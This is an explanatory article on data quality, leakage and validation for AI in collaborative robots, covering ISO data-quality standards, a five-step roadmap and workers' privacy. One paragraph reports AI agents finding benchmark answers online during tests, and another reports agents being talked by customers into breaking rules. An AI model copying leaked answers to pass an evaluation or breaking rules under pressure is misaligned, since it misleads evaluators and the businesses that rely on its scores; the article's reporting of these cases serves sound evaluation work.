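An assessor who knows the real mix can correct for this by weighting the results, as long as the test included enough hard cases. In a test of 1,000 cases with 5% hard ones, the 20% failure rate comes from ten failures in 50 cases. At 95% confidence, that is compatible with a true failure rate of about 10% to 34% in hard cases, and therefore roughly 3% to 7.5% overall in real use. Testing a larger share of hard cases than occurs in real use, then weighting them down, gives a more precise estimate.

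This correction cannot help with cases the test left out entirely. *Collaborative Intelligence for Safety-Critical Industries* notes that studies predicting people's movements from physiological signals used small datasets with few participants. If no participant wore gloves, worked night shifts or had a tremor, no weighting can show how the system would perform with people who do. Xiong and colleagues point out that different robot operators can also produce different data for the same task.

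A benchmark score also depends on how the customers in its tasks behave. Only some τ-bench tasks include a customer who keeps pushing for an exception to the rules. Kirgis and colleagues counted how often agents gave in on 13 such tasks. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same score on the benchmark, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to be talked into breaking a rule. An airline whose customers learn to insist would see a large difference between the two.

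### Test material in the training data

A system can also do well on a test because some of the test data was in its training data, a problem called leakage. Suppose a hand detector misses one gloved hand in 100 in new recordings, but only one in 10,000 in recordings it was trained on. If half the test recordings were also in the training data, the measured miss rate would be about one in 200, half the true rate.

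Near copies are harder to find than exact copies. Mehak and colleagues, for example, cut their recordings of people operating a robot into segments a few seconds long. If researchers assigned such segments to training and testing at random, one segment of a person's brain activity could end up in the training data and the next in the test data. The model could then score well by recognising the person. To find out how well it works for a new operator, researchers have to test it on people whose recordings were all kept out of the training data.

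AI agents with internet access can find the answers during the test. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* cites cybersecurity agents that found solutions in blogs and coding agents that looked up later versions of the program they were supposed to repair. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes a run in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the task's result in the benchmark's dataset online but continued without using it. Evaluators cannot tell from a score whether an agent copied an answer it found, so they have to read the logs. They can also block access to the answers or generate new test cases for each evaluation.

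### A roadmap drawn from existing standards

Most of these problems are cheaper to prevent than to correct. Mehak and colleagues, who include the lead author of the 2024 review of 91 papers, propose a procedure for collaborative robots based on existing international standards. They start from three aspects of data quality defined in ISO 8000-8:

- Syntactic quality means that data follow the required format. In the valve cell, every time stamp would have the same number of digits.
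- Semantic quality means that data correspond to what they represent. The time stamp would give the moment when the hand was really there.
- Pragmatic quality means that data suit their purpose. One picture a second might be enough to count visitors to the cell, but not to stop the arm.

A file with the 100-millisecond error can still pass an automatic format check, because the error is semantic. Whether the error matters is a pragmatic question that depends on how the data are used. For example, it hardly affects a count of finished valves.

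The procedure has five steps, which Mehak and colleagues base mainly on ISO 8000-61, a reference model for managing data quality:

1. Decide what the whole system and its AI component must do well, given their function and how critical they are.
2. Turn those needs into requirements for the data, such as accuracy, completeness and timeliness.
3. List what could spoil the data, including human factors, and plan how to prevent or handle it.
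4. Apply the plan while defining, collecting, labelling, cleaning and checking the dataset.
5. Report the problems that remain, estimate their effect on the system and improve the plan.

The first three steps come before anyone collects data. Mehak and colleagues observe that people usually start managing data quality only after collection, when it is too late to recover a signal that no sensor recorded. They also allow looser requirements for background information than for the data that train the AI.

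The researchers applied the procedure to two laboratory studies at Irish Manufacturing Research. In the first, participants guided a robot arm by hand to teach it to place an object and to push one along a slider. Cameras recorded their posture, a wearable eye tracker recorded where they looked, and they filled in questionnaires about workload. The plan set requirements in advance, such as a camera rate of 60 frames a second and an eye-tracker delay below 10 milliseconds. Parts of the body still disappeared from the cameras' view, and the researchers filled the gaps with smoothing software. Some participants had never worked with a robot, and nobody could tell how good a demonstration was until the robot had carried it out.

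In the second study, participants remotely operated a robot arm with a hot cutting wire. The researchers wanted to train a model to recognise mental workload from brain activity, measured 500 times a second, and eye movements, measured 60 times a second. The labels came partly from questionnaires after each task. The manufacturers' software didn't record absolute time stamps, so the researchers used a shared protocol to synchronise the signals. This sometimes failed, and they aligned those recordings by hand, with less precision. They flagged the affected data and advised caution when using them to evaluate the model.

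The second study also shows how two requirements can conflict. The researchers asked participants to avoid unnecessary movements, because muscle activity disturbs the measurement of brain signals, but they also wanted the data to include the movements that operators make at work. Cleaner laboratory data may therefore be less representative of a real shift.

Mehak and colleagues present the studies as a demonstration of the procedure's "application and efficacy". The studies show that a team can follow the procedure and that doing so leads it to record problems that might otherwise go unnoticed. They do not show that the procedure improves data or makes a system more reliable, because the researchers did not compare data collected with and without the plan. The researchers also had not published the datasets and did not report how well a model trained on them performed. A fair comparison would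 have two teams collect data for the same task, only one of them using the plan, and then test a model trained on each dataset against a third, carefully checked dataset.

The researchers' summaries of both studies list no applicable standard for combining and synchronising different kinds of data.

### The newer ISO/IEC 5259 standards

The roadmap appeared in December 2024 and relies on general standards for data and software. By then, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC had begun to publish a series specifically about data for analytics and machine learning, ISO/IEC 5259. Its main parts are:

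| Part | Subject | Published |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overview and terminology | 2024 |
| 2 | Measures of data quality | November 2024 |
| 3 | Requirements for managing data quality | July 2024 |
| 4 | Framework for the process | 2024 |
| 5 | Governance | February 2025 |

Someone following the roadmap today would probably start with part 2 for the second step. AI Standards Hub's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024) explains that part 2 builds on the ISO 8000 series, ISO/IEC 25012 and ISO/IEC 25024. Mehak and colleagues used all of these, so the new series extends their approach. ISO (2025) describes part 5 as mainly for senior managers and as covering the "why" and "who" of data quality, not the "how". The standards body CEN has adopted part 1 as a European standard, *EN ISO/IEC 5259-1:2025* (2025).

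The series does not specify how good the data for a particular cell must be. Part 3 does not define a detailed process, methods or metrics (ISO/IEC, 2024). A manufacturer could manage its data in an orderly way and still accept a clock error of 100 milliseconds. The assessor has to derive the limit from the failure event. For example, if a near miss means coming within 20 centimetres, and the measured distance may be wrong by at most 2 centimetres, the clocks must agree to within 12.5 milliseconds at a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second.

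### Representative data and workers' privacy

To find out whether a cell is safe for everyone who will use it, an assessor needs data on people who differ in height, age, experience, eyesight, health and alertness. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 100 for each of ten groups takes 299 independent, failure-free trials per group, or 2,990 in total. For each new group, the assessor also needs another personal detail about the participants.

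However, data minimisation requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need for their purpose. Mehak and colleagues warn that physiological monitoring could stigmatise workers. If a fatigue monitor checks an alert worker 20 times a shift and wrongly flags them in 5% of checks, it produces an average of one false alarm per shift. A manager who sees those alarms might conclude that the worker is unfit for the job. Removing names offers little protection in a small workshop, where a detail such as being the only left-handed worker can identify someone.

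Poor privacy can also make the data less representative. Workers who fear that their employer will use the recordings against them may refuse to take part or behave unusually carefully. Suppose 20% of workers refuse, and they would have had 3 contacts per 1,000 reaches, while the others have 1. The test would then show a rate of 1 per 1,000, when the true rate for the whole workforce is 1.4.

Some measures protect workers' privacy while keeping the data useful for validation. A camera system can store the positions of hands and bodies but not faces, and a code can replace each worker's name. With these codes, the assessor can still separate training data from test data by person and account for repeated trials by the same operator. An outside assessor could hold the recordings and give the employer only results for the whole cell.

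Other choices involve a trade-off. If the company deletes all video after extracting the hand positions, nobody can later discover that the software missed a grey glove, but keeping all of it would expose workers to years of surveillance. One compromise is to keep video of every contact and near miss, and a small random sample of ordinary reaches, for a fixed period and under restricted access. The random sample is essential because the software that missed the glove may also have failed to report the near miss.
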